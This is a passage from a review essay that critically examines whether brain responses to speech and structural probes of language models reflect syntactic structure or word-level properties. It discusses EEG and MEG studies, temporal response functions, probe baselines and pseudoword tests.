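Word skipping could be a simpler explanation for this result. In "the girl lived in the house", the central words are "girl", "lived" and "house", and only one of the five steps in the printed order joins two of them. A reader who skips "the" and "in" because they are short and common moves from "girl" to "lived" to "house", so both steps join central words. A fair baseline would simulate skipping at the rates expected from each word's length and frequency.

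The EEG analysis did control for length, frequency and surprisal, and activity was still related to syntactic depth from 108 milliseconds before the eyes landed on a word until 126 milliseconds after (p = 0.019). An effect this early is plausible because readers can see part of the next word before looking at it, and the effects of frequency and surprisal also began before the eyes arrived. But Wang and colleagues tested five predictors in six scalp regions without correcting for the number of tests. Three of the thirty tests were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

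## Does syntax explain brain responses to natural speech beyond word-level predictors?

Most of the brain experiments described so far used short, evenly timed sentences built on one template. Stories and conversation are much less regular. To test whether syntax affects the brain's response to them, researchers mostly use the same kind of regression as the reading studies.

### Natural speech has no phrase rate

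Kazanina and Tavano (2023) make the most detailed case against generalising from evenly timed streams. Ding criticised their article, *What neural oscillations can and cannot do for syntactic structure building*, for misreading the 2016 study. Kazanina and Tavano argue against the idea that a slow brain rhythm groups words into phrases, with one cycle per phrase. A similar proposal for syllables is plausible because syllables do not overlap, and most last about as long as one cycle of a 4 to 7 Hz rhythm. Phrases do overlap, and their lengths do not match a rhythm's cycle this consistently.

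Kazanina and Tavano counted the syllables in 88,378 phrases of more than one word from a collection of parsed text. The phrases had between 2 and at least 35 syllables. Half had two to five, about 20% had at least 12, and 5% had at least 25. At four syllables per second, these lengths correspond to very different rates:

| Syllables in the phrase | Duration | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 s | 2 Hz |
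| 5 | 1.25 s | 0.8 Hz |
| 12 | 3 s | 0.33 Hz |
| 25 | 6.25 s | 0.16 Hz |

Phrases also overlap in time. "A remote village" is part of "from a remote village", which is part of "man in a tunic from a remote village", so successive cycles of a rhythm cannot each hold one phrase. Some grammatical links connect words that are not adjacent. In "What did John say that the grey monkey ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", and cutting the question into consecutive pieces would not connect the two.

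These are strong objections to the idea that a rhythm builds phrases, but they don't refute the structural account of the peaks. Kazanina and Tavano suggest that the 1 and 2 Hz peaks may arise because listeners build phrases and sentences at regular intervals and then clear them from working memory. The rhythm would then be a by-product of structure building. They also think oscillations may help relate words that are far apart, which is a different function from dividing speech into pieces.

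The objections do limit how far the results generalise. After a few sentences like "dry fur rubs skin", a listener can predict where every phrase will end before hearing the words. This isn't possible with a story, and listeners may group its words differently or less thoroughly.

### Phrase tracking in spoken sentences

Some researchers still look for responses at the typical rate of phrases in natural speech. Instead of a sharp peak, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another:

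MI(EEG; speech) = H(EEG) + H(speech) − H(EEG, speech)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty about both signals together. If the signals are unrelated, this term equals the sum of the other two, so the mutual information is zero.

Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units*, analysed EEG from 38 people who heard five kinds of Dutch material, translated here:

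- **Sentences:** "The boy will help his sister with her homework."
- **Idioms:** "The directorate will keep a finger on the wrist", which means that it will check that everything goes right.
- **Syntactic prose**, or grammatical nonsense: "An achievement will lead the concept to the sleeves."
- **Jabberwocky:** "The jormen will malp his lumse with her luisberk."
- **Word lists:** the words of the sentences in scrambled order.

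The researchers filtered the EEG to 1.1–2.1 Hz, the range of phrase rates in their recordings. They compared it with the changing loudness of the speech and with an artificial syntax signal that was 1 during the last word of each phrase and 0 at all other times. The table shows how each material compared with ordinary sentences.

| Material | Tracking of loudness | Tracking of the syntax signal |
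|---|---|---|
| Idioms | No significant difference (p = 0.61) | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Syntactic prose | Weaker (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| Jabberwocky | Weaker (p = 0.002) | Weaker (p < 0.001) |
| Word lists | Weaker (p = 0.041) | Weaker (p = 0.005) |

The N400 response to the last word differed between sentences and each of the other three grammatical materials, so listeners noticed the differences in meaning. Coopmans and colleagues conclude that phrase tracking reflects structure building, whether or not the result makes sense. They say the response to Jabberwocky was weaker because pseudowords lack information a listener needs to build phrases, such as which objects a verb takes.

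The loudness results are hard to interpret. The gap between sentences and word lists was not significantly smaller when the team played both backwards (p = 0.40 for the interaction), so at least part of the gap may come from acoustic differences between the recordings. Such differences could also explain why syntactic prose differed from sentences only on this measure.

The syntax signal avoids the acoustic problem but has a lexical one. In the Dutch version of the example sentence, the phrase-final words ("boy", "sister", "homework" and "help") are also the only content words. The rest are articles, pronouns, a preposition and an auxiliary verb. All the grammatical materials have the same basic structure, so the syntax signal largely coincides with one that marks content words.

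The lexical account therefore predicts much the same results. In Jabberwocky, the marked words are pseudowords. In the word lists, the marks stay at the second, fifth, eighth and ninth words, which in the scrambled example are "will", "homework", "help" and "with". Coopmans and colleagues have a good argument against transitional probability, because syntactic prose and Jabberwocky both contain improbable sequences, yet tracking of the syntax signal was stronger for syntactic prose (p < 0.001). But this comparison does not separate structure from word properties, since syntactic prose also has real content words.

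A more detailed signal, which counts how many phrases end at each word, produced the same pattern of results and did not seem to improve the tracking measure. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the brain responds to phrase-final words, but little evidence that it responds to how phrases are nested.

### Does phrase tracking depend on the task?

Listeners might track phrases only because they are paying attention to the timescale of phrases. *Neural tracking of phrases in spoken language comprehension is automatic and task-dependent* (Ten Oever, Carta and colleagues, 2022) tested this with MEG recordings from 19 people. They heard sentences and word lists, either passively or while doing a task about syllables, single words or combinations of words. The team measured the mutual information between speech loudness and brain activity at 0.8–1.1 Hz.

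| Region | Sentences compared with word lists | Effect of task |
|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal gyrus | Stronger | None found |
| Middle temporal gyrus | Stronger, but not during passive listening (p = 0.865) | Changed the gap between sentences and lists (p = 0.035) |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | Stronger | Stronger in the word-combination task than in the single-word task (p = 0.028) |

The word-combination task did not raise the response to lists to about the level of sentences, which is evidence against attention to a timescale as the whole explanation. The frontal result fits the chunking account, because the response there increased when people had to combine words, whether or not the words formed sentences. But that effect was small, and the comparisons with the passive and syllable tasks were not quite significant (p = 0.052 and 0.064).

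Acoustics are less of a worry here than in the previous experiment, because an earlier study with the same materials found no such difference for reversed speech. But the choice of frequency range is questionable. Kazanina and Tavano criticise the earlier study for deriving the 0.8–1.1 Hz range only from adjective–noun and verb–noun pairs, so that "brown birds" counts as a phrase but "the brown birds" does not.

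### Temporal response functions

Mutual information gives one number for a whole frequency range. To separate the effects of several features, researchers use a temporal response function (TRF), which describes how the brain signal changes in the second or so after a feature occurs. The predicted signal at time *t* is

ŷ(t) = Σ_f Σ_k β_f(τₖ) · x_f(t − τₖ)

Here x_f is the value of feature *f* over time, τₖ is a delay, and β_f(τₖ) is the strength of the response to that feature after that delay. A word-level feature such as surprisal has a value at the start of each word and is zero elsewhere. Suppose that one word has the value 3 and the next word, which starts 300 milliseconds later, has the value 1. The feature's predicted contribution 400 milliseconds after the first word begins is

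3 · β(400) + 1 · β(100)

Responses to successive words can overlap in this way, so the method needs no even timing and no pauses.

The researcher estimates the β values from one part of the recording and uses them to predict a different part. Repeating this without one feature shows how much that feature adds to prediction accuracy. Testing on separate data matters because a model with more features nearly always fits its training data better, even if the extra features are useless.

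### Node counts in Dutch fairy tales

In *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025) applied this method to MEG recordings from 24 people who listened to 49 minutes of Dutch fairy tales. They drew a phrase tree by hand for each of the 791 sentences, which contain 8,551 words in total.

The syntactic feature was node count, the number of new nodes (labelled points in the tree) that a parser adds at each word. Their example is "the boy sleeps", where D stands for determiner:

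```
         S
     ____|____
    |         |
    NP        VP
  __|__       |
 |     |      |
 D     N      V
 |     |      |
the   boy   sleeps
```

The tree has six nodes, but three kinds of parser add them at different times:

- **A top-down parser** adds a node as soon as the next word needs it. Before "the", it adds S, NP and D.
- **A bottom-up parser** adds a node only when all its parts are complete. At "the", it can add only D. It adds S at the end.
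- **A left-corner parser** adds a node once its first part is complete. At "the", it adds D and then NP, without waiting for the noun.

| Parser | the | boy | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Left-corner | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The base model contained the sound's energy and its sudden rises in eight frequency bands, the start of each word, and three word-level predictors: word frequency, surprisal and entropy (uncertainty about the next word). Surprisal and entropy came from a Dutch version of GPT-2 that used up to 30 preceding words or word parts. Adding any one of the three node counts to the base model improved predictions of brain activity at 0.5–4 Hz.

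The team then put all three counts in one model and removed each in turn. The table shows where removing a count reduced accuracy on unseen data. The *t* values are averages over each brain area, and the significance threshold was p < 0.0083.

| Node count | Where it improved predictions | After adding prosodic boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Much of the left hemisphere (t = 5.49, p = 0.0034) and the right anterior temporal lobe (t = 2.60, p = 0.0075) | Stable |
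| Bottom-up | Around Heschl's gyrus (t = 3.84, p = 0.0081) | Smaller gain |
| Left-corner | Where the frontal and temporal lobes meet, on the left (t = 5.72, p = 0.0057) and right (t = 3.35, p = 0.0081) | Smaller gain |

The last column comes from a check for prosody. Bottom-up counts are high where phrases end, and speakers often mark those places with a change in pitch or timing. Prosodic boundary strength correlated with bottom-up node counts at 0.34 but with top-down counts at only 0.04, so prosody is a poor explanation of the top-down result.

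Coopmans and colleagues interpret this result as evidence that Dutch listeners build structure predictively, without claiming that the brain starts at the top of the tree. They had expected left-corner counts to do worse in Dutch than in English because a Dutch verb often follows its object. In the Dutch order "the student has a documentary about the universe seen", a left-corner parser adds the verb phrase only after the whole object, which seems too late for a listener who anticipates what comes next.

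Word properties could still explain part of the top-down gain. Top-down counts tend to be high at the beginning of sentences and phrases, often on articles and prepositions, as with "the" in the example. The base model had no predictor for part of speech or position in the sentence. Word frequency partly distinguishes articles from nouns, but a larger response to the first word of every sentence could be mistaken for predictive structure building. Adding these two predictors to the base model would be a simple check.

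The parser also always uses the correct structure, even where a listener could not yet know it. For example, a noun can get a higher top-down count because a modifier follows it, although the listener has not yet heard any of the modifier. If the counts reflect real predictions, they should be less accurate at such points, but the analysis did not test this separately.

Results from other languages make it harder to conclude which type of parser fits best. Coopmans and colleagues cite studies of spontaneous speech in English and Hebrew, in which measures of phrase endings did better than measures of phrase beginnings. In a study of Japanese, a left-corner parser did better than a top-down one, even though Japanese verbs come last. They suggest that listeners adapt their strategy to the language and predict less when speech is full of hesitations, and that the Japanese study measured how listeners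 resolve ambiguities, not how they build structure. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. The evidence that some syntactic measure improves predictions is much stronger than the evidence that a particular parser does best.

### Syntax and statistics in the same recordings

*The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency neural dynamics* (Weissbart and Martin, 2024) compared syntactic and statistical features using MEG recordings from 25 Dutch speakers. The syntactic features were a word's depth in the phrase tree and the number of phrases it closes. The statistical features were surprisal and entropy from GPT-2.

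To test a pair of features, they shuffled the features' values among the words but kept the words' timing. This was stricter than leaving the features out, because the control model had the same number of predictors and the same timing, and differed only in whether each value belonged to the right word. They trained the models on all the story parts but one and tested them on the remaining part.

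Both pairs of features improved predictions in all four frequency bands analysed, from 0.5 to 80 Hz. The model with both pairs did better in every band than the models with only one. Syntactic features did better than statistical ones only at 0.5–4 Hz (p < 0.005), and they improved predictions over a longer stretch of time around each word.

The participants also heard stories in French, which they did not speak fluently. Their brain activity below 8 Hz followed the loudness of the French stories more closely than that of the Dutch ones (p = 0.01). Close tracking of loudness therefore does not indicate comprehension, which is another reason to be cautious about the mutual-information results based on loudness.

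In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, *The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency dynamics*, Weissbart and Martin call the separation of structure and statistics "a false dichotomy" when the brain processes language. In the published abstract, they write only that the findings "challenge a strict separation". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The combined model did better because each pair of features predicted something that the other did not, which means that structure and statistics are at least partly separable. An account of comprehension still doesn't have to be purely structural or purely statistical if the brain uses both kinds of information.

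Their stronger evidence for joint processing is that both kinds of feature improved predictions in overlapping brain regions and affected the coupling between slow and fast brain activity. Overlap in MEG is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different groups of neurons in the same region can respond to different things. The model also just adds the effects of the features. To show that the brain combines them, a researcher could test whether the response to a surprising word changes with the word's position in the phrase.

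The two MEG studies may not be independent. Both used nine story parts by Andersen and the Brothers Grimm, lasting 49 minutes in total, and both recorded brain responses with the same type of scanner at the same university. They probably share many recordings, so their agreement should count for less than a replication with new listeners.

### How far regression can separate the predictors

A standard check for overlap between predictors is the variance inflation factor:

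VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors can explain. Weissbart and Martin report VIFs below 2 for all their features, so more than half of each feature's variance was independent of the others. In the fairy-tale study by Coopmans and colleagues, the VIF was 5.09 for top-down counts and 9.75 for left-corner counts. The other predictors therefore explained about 80% of the variance in top-down counts and 90% in left-corner counts, leaving only the rest to identify their separate effects.

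Coopmans and colleagues repeated the analysis with one node count at a time, which brought every VIF below 5, and found similar results. This makes the estimates more stable, but each count's estimate can then include effects it shares with the other two. The check therefore supports an effect of syntax in general more than it supports one parser over another.

A low VIF cannot reveal overlap with something missing from the model, such as part of speech. It also doesn't help if a word-level predictor is an inaccurate measure of what it stands for. Suppose that the brain responds only to how unexpected a word is to the listener, and that node count has no effect. Let the true unexpectedness have a variance of 1, and let GPT-2's surprisal equal it plus random error with a variance of 0.5. If node count has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value and none with the error, then:

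| Predictors | Share of the true response explained |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 67% |
| Surprisal and node count | 70% |

Node count improves the prediction because it correlates with some of what GPT-2 did not capture. That correlation also exists in unseen data, so the improvement would appear there too. Testing on unseen data protects against chance patterns, but not against this kind of error.

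Including surprisal also creates an opposite bias, because surprisal partly reflects syntax and can absorb structural effects, as it can in reading times. When Coopmans and colleagues removed surprisal, entropy and word frequency from the baseline, all three node counts explained more variance, and top-down counts still explained the most. This choice of baseline therefore affects the size of the syntactic effect but not the ranking of the parsers.

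### What a small gain means

The gains in these studies are small in absolute terms. In the 2023 preprint by Weissbart and Martin, the scale showing the gain in correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity ends at 0.025. An increase in correlation from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, would raise the explained variance from 0.25% to 0.36%.

This doesn't mean that syntax plays a small part in comprehension, because most of the MEG signal is unrelated to the speech, and the response to sound is far larger than the response to linguistic features. A better comparison is with the gain from word statistics (surprisal and entropy) in the same recordings. The gain from syntax was about as large, and it was larger at the lowest frequencies.

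Small gains are more of a problem when identifying their cause. In the invented example, inaccurate surprisal made node count appear to explain an extra 3 percentage points of the response to words. If that response made up 1% of the MEG signal, the false gain would be 0.03% of the signal. Researchers could confidently attribute a gain to phrase building only if it were clearly larger than such errors.

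Significance tests can't rule out the possibility that an omitted word property explains a gain, because they measure how consistent the gain is across listeners. In the fairy-tale study, top-down counts improved predictions in the left inferior frontal gyrus with t(23) = 5.54, which is strong evidence of a gain in most listeners, but an omitted word property would probably affect most listeners too. The results are good evidence that brain activity carries information related to syntax beyond frequency, surprisal and entropy, and weaker evidence that this information comes from building phrases.

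### The same words in sentences and lists

Another approach is to put the same words in different contexts. *Delta-band neural responses to individual words are modulated by sentence processing* found that slow responses to words differed between sentences and word lists, even after a correction for predictability. Slaats and colleagues used TRFs to measure the response to word frequency. A word's frequency is the same in both contexts, so the comparison doesn't depend on a theory of grammar or a particular parser.

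The slow response to word frequency involved left temporal and posterior frontal areas in both conditions, but it appeared later in the lists. Whether inferior frontal areas responded to word frequency also depended on context. Activity between 4 and 8 Hz in right frontal areas was stronger for the lists about 100 milliseconds after a word began.

Like the context effect that Chen and colleagues found, these differences are evidence against a fixed response to each word. They are weaker evidence that the brain builds phrases, because sentences also have a coherent meaning and may be easier to pay attention to. A helpful context might let people recognise words sooner, which would explain the delay in the lists even if the brain did not respond to phrases.

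The word lists may also have contained a little structure. According to *A 204-subject multimodal neuroimaging dataset to study language processing*, which describes the recordings, the experimenters scrambled the sentences so that no three or more consecutive words formed a coherent fragment. Two-word phrases could therefore remain, which would make any effect of structure look smaller. Adding grammatical nonsense to the comparison would help more than stricter scrambling, because it would keep the phrases but remove most of the coherent meaning that helps people recognise words.

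## Do syntactic probes of language models read syntax or words?

Researchers can read every internal state of a language model exactly, which they can't do with a brain, so they can train a probe to reconstruct a sentence's whole syntactic tree. But a probe might reconstruct much of that tree from word order, word types and meaning, so its success, like the brain responses, leaves open whether the signal encodes sentence structure.

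### The structural probe

Most syntactic probes look for a dependency tree, which links words directly to one another. Every word except the main one has a link to its head, the word it depends on. "The old dog barked" has this tree:

```
    barked
      |
     dog
    __|__
   |     |
  the   old
```

In a dependency tree, a word and everything below it usually form a phrase, such as "the old dog". Dependency trees therefore show hierarchical structure, though in less detail than phrase trees. For example, the dependency tree for "dry fur rubs skin" does not group "rubs skin" as a separate unit.

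The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" is one link from each of the other three words, which are two links from one another.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer gives every word a new vector that depends on the words around it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between these vectors match distances in the tree. If words *i* and *j* have the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, their probe predicts

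tree distance ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared values. B is a matrix that keeps some directions in the vectors and discards others. Training adjusts only B, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

Suppose that B turns the four words' vectors into these:

| Word | Vector after B |
|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0) |
| old | (0, 1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 0, 0) |
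| barked | (0, 0, 1) |

The predicted distance from "the" to "dog" is 1² = 1, and from "the" to "barked" it is 1² + (−1)² = 2. All six distances match the tree. The distances have to be squared because no arrangement of points in ordinary space puts three words one unit from "dog" and two units from each other.

Real predictions are less exact, so the researcher builds a minimum spanning tree, which joins the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop. If the predicted distances were 0.8 for the–old, 0.9 for old–dog, 1.1 for dog–barked and larger for every other pair, the tree would wrongly link "the" to "old", but its other two links would be correct.

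Joining each word to the next gives the same result. For "dry fur rubs skin", it gives the correct tree, so the sentences from the brain experiments would be a poor test of a probe.

Hewitt and Manning tested their probe on newspaper sentences with human-annotated trees. They used two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, and several baselines:

| What the tree is based on | Correct links | Correlation with true distances |
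|---|---|---|
| Joining neighbouring words, no probe | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Average of layer-0 vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| ELMo's layer 0 plus a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

Letting B keep more than 64 to 128 of the roughly one thousand dimensions did not improve the trees. A second probe used the squared length of a vector to predict a word's depth in the tree. It identified the main word in 90.1% of sentences with BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

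The essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses "the chef who went to the store was out of food" to show why a language model might learn such trees. The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who is out of food. In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store", so a model with access to these distances could better predict how the text continues.

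### Word identity and position

Layer 0 contains each word's vector before the model has combined it with any other word. A probe trained on ELMo's layer-0 vectors does worse than a baseline that joins neighbouring words, because the vectors contain no information about position. The fact that "the" usually depends on a noun is not enough, because in a sentence with two nouns, every "the" has the same vector and the probe can't match each one to its noun.

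The untrained layer is a stricter baseline because, like ELMo, it mixes information from the surrounding words in order. The 17-point gap between it and ELMo's first layer must therefore come from training.

That training could have taught the model syntax, but it also teaches which words tend to occur together and which have related meanings. These baselines show that word identity and position are not enough to produce the trees, but they don't rule out that learned word statistics are enough.

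In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) instead subtract each word's layer-0 vector from its later vectors before they train the probe. This removes the original vector but keeps whatever the model computes from it in later layers, such as how closely the word's meaning fits its neighbours.

### Memorisation by the probe

A probe also learns from its own training data, and a powerful one could memorise how each word usually behaves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by training probes on meaningless tasks with the same kind of output as the real ones. For parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 labels at random and kept it wherever it occurred. For dependency links, each word got one of three rules at random, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

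The only way to learn such a task is to memorise words. The probe's selectivity is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Task | Probe, using ELMo's layer 1 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
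| Links | Bilinear (one matrix compares two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large neural network labels parts of speech about as accurately as the linear probe, but it can also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivities for the two tasks are not comparable, because memorising one of three rules per word is easier than memorising one of 45 labels.

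Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe labels parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it can more easily identify each word there and use that as a clue.

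They did not test the structural probe. Its single matrix makes it more like the bilinear probe than the neural networks, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its success. But a selective probe can still rely on general word patterns. For example, it can learn that an article depends on the next noun, a rule about word types and their order, without memorising individual words.

### Information beyond a baseline

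Subtracting a baseline score can hide what context contributes. Suppose that a word's identity is enough to label 90 words out of 100, and that a later layer contains the answers for the other 10 and nothing about the first 90. A probe of that layer alone would do worse than the baseline, and the difference would be negative. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the probe both sources at once:

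gain = score(baseline and layer together) − score(baseline alone)

In the example, the gain is 100 − 90 = 10.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and measured the gain in bits, which is the average drop in the surprisal of the correct label. A gain of one bit means that the typical probability of the correct label doubles. ELMo's first layer added 0.22 bits for parts of speech and 1.00 bit for dependency labels, which name a word's role, such as subject or object. It makes sense that context helps more with roles, since "fur" is usually a noun but can be a subject or an object.

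The method also changed the comparison between layers. With simple subtraction, the second layer seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20), but the two layers' conditional gains were nearly equal (0.20 bits against 0.22).

Conditional probing removes only what the baseline contains, and here the baseline was the word's own layer-0 vector. If the model had recorded only that "rubs" comes before "skin", this would help the probe label "skin" as an object and count as a gain. To rule out such local patterns, the baseline would also have to include the vectors of neighbouring words, just as a reading-time regression has to include all the relevant word properties.

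### Probing with pseudowords

Word meanings can also reveal a sentence's syntax tree. In "the chef cooked the soup", someone who knew only what the content words meant could guess that "chef" was the subject. To remove this clue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on Jabberwocky sentences. They made these by replacing each word with a pseudoword wherever one of the same grammatical type was available, and kept the original trees.

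They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe has the same parameters but is trained to predict the correct spanning tree, and they scored it by the share of correct links.

With the perceptron probe, the three models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three stayed above the baselines, and BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions.

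The structural probe gave a worse picture. A simple baseline ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. The models' lead over it shrank sharply:

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on Jabberwocky | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from joining neighbouring words.

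These results are good evidence that the probes used meaning, or something else that pseudowords lack, but weaker evidence that the models don't represent syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the weakness may lie in the probes, which were not trained on pseudowords. They say that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on Jabberwocky, but they did not have enough pseudowords to do this.

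Even a perfect parser would show part of the drop. In "she ate pasta with friends", the last two words belong with "ate", whereas in "she ate pasta with sauce" they belong with "pasta". When pseudowords replace "ate", "pasta" and "friends", a parser can't tell which structure is right, yet the test counts only the original one as correct. Coopmans and colleagues explained Dutch listeners' weaker response to Jabberwocky in a similar way.

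Nonsense sentences made of real words avoid the problem of unfamiliar words. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues made such sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian for *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023). Dependency probes again did worse on the nonsense sentences than on the originals, so unfamiliar words cannot be the whole explanation. But *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), which swapped words for others that occur in similar syntactic contexts, found that probes could still recover phrases from the resulting nonsense sentences.

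Success on nonsense doesn't prove that a model builds phrases either, because Jabberwocky keeps the grammatical words, the word endings and the order of the parts of speech. BERT's remaining lead shows that the probe can find links without normal word meanings, but it might find many of the same links in a model that had learned only typical sequences of word categories. Frank and Yang's category-only simulation raised the same problem for brain responses to grammatical nonsense.

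### Nearby words mislead the probes

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied these probes to larger models and examined where the probes fail. It tested the structural probe and an extended version that also predicts the type and direction of each link, using BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

The probes tended to link words that were close together. Three words between subject and verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, which produced the wrong tree. The essay on structural probes had shown a few examples from BERT in which the probe placed the subject and verb close together despite several nouns between them, so those examples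 were probably too favourable.

Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, but word order mattered more. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent. The probe found such inner links more easily than the outer ones, although a person has to keep track of more unfinished clauses to reach them.

Diego-Simón and colleagues give three possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so the probe may have learned to prefer such links. The models may also store trees in a form that a linear probe can't read, or may not represent the trees accurately. Training the probe on sentences with more long links would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

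How surprising a word was had little effect on the probes, which is evidence against the idea that they work only where the next word is easy to predict. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore suggest that the probes should generalise better to nonsense than to long or deep links. They did not test nonsense sentences, and the earlier drops on such sentences suggest caution. A word can be surprising and still be related in meaning to its head. And in "the chef cooked the saddle", "saddle" is unexpected, but "chef" and "cooked" still go together.

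### Clauses with the same tree distance

A probe that finds only the trees it was trained on may also miss other syntax. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared three kinds of question in which the second subject and its verb are always one link apart:

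| Question | Words between subject and verb | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see **him eat**? | 0 | Baseline |
| What did she expect **him** to **eat**? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think **he ate**? | 0 | Shorter |

All 13 models showed this pattern in most of their layers. Differences were typically about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with baseline distances of around 2 to 3. Because the true distance never changes, the probe must be picking up something besides the tree distances it learned to predict.

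Chen and Chin connect the pattern to phases, which are clause-sized units in one version of Noam Chomsky's grammar. They propose that a model represents words as closer together when they share a phase. But their account includes two opposing effects for "he ate". One boundary increases the distance between the words and a shared phase reduces it, so the account predicts a shorter distance only if the shared phase has the stronger effect.

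Word forms offer another explanation. "He" is nearly always the subject of a nearby verb, while "him" is usually an object, which could bring "he" and "ate" closer. The extra "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, because the probes tend to assign shorter distances to words that are near each other in the sentence. Chen and Chin correctly argue that word order alone can't explain both changes, but word order and word forms together might.

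Their control for word meaning doesn't rule this out. It used the same main verb in "what did she expect he ate?" and "what did she expect him to eat?", and the second type again had the longer distance in every model. This makes the main verb's meaning an unlikely cause, but the questions still differ in "he" and "him", "ate" and "eat", and the added "to".

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that kept the words of the question the same and replaced only the model's internal state at the main verb. Replacing the state for a verb like "expect" with the state for one like "think" should shorten the distance between "him" and "eat" and lengthen the distance between "what" and "him". The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, while swaps between verbs of the same type had no consistent effect. In those 8 models, the distances depend on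 which kind of clause the main verb takes. This information is syntactic, though a model could store it as a property of each verb.

The same difficulty affects attempts to separate syntax from meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the two are partly separable in sentence vectors, with meaning clearest in the middle layers and syntax noticeable across a wider range. But it treats sentences as having the same syntax if their parts of speech occur in the same sequence, so what it calls syntax may largely be the order of word categories.

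### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If a probe measures syntax that a model relies on, models with better probe scores should also be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure grammar, they checked whether each model gave an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one, using 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs.

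None of the three kinds of syntactic probe significantly predicted the models' overall scores (p = 0.117 for the structural probe). Two of the probes predicted performance on agreement with words such as "herself". But a control probe, which had learned only how similar words of the same category are, also predicted one of the grammar scores, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

The overall null result is fairly weak evidence by itself, because there were only 32 models and their overall scores did not vary much, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

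The comparison within models is more informative. For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in about 40 to 60% of cases for most models. If each succeeded half the time, independently of the other, this would happen in 50% of cases. Either the models don't use these links to choose a sentence, or the probe's errors, such as its preference for nearby words, hide the fact that they do.

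Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a clearer gap between what a probe recovers and what the model answers, using pairs such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is meant to leave in the first sentence and John in the second, so choosing the nearest noun works only for the first. On the "promised" type, Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the correct paraphrase 58.3% of the time, while the best probe recovered the right person every time.

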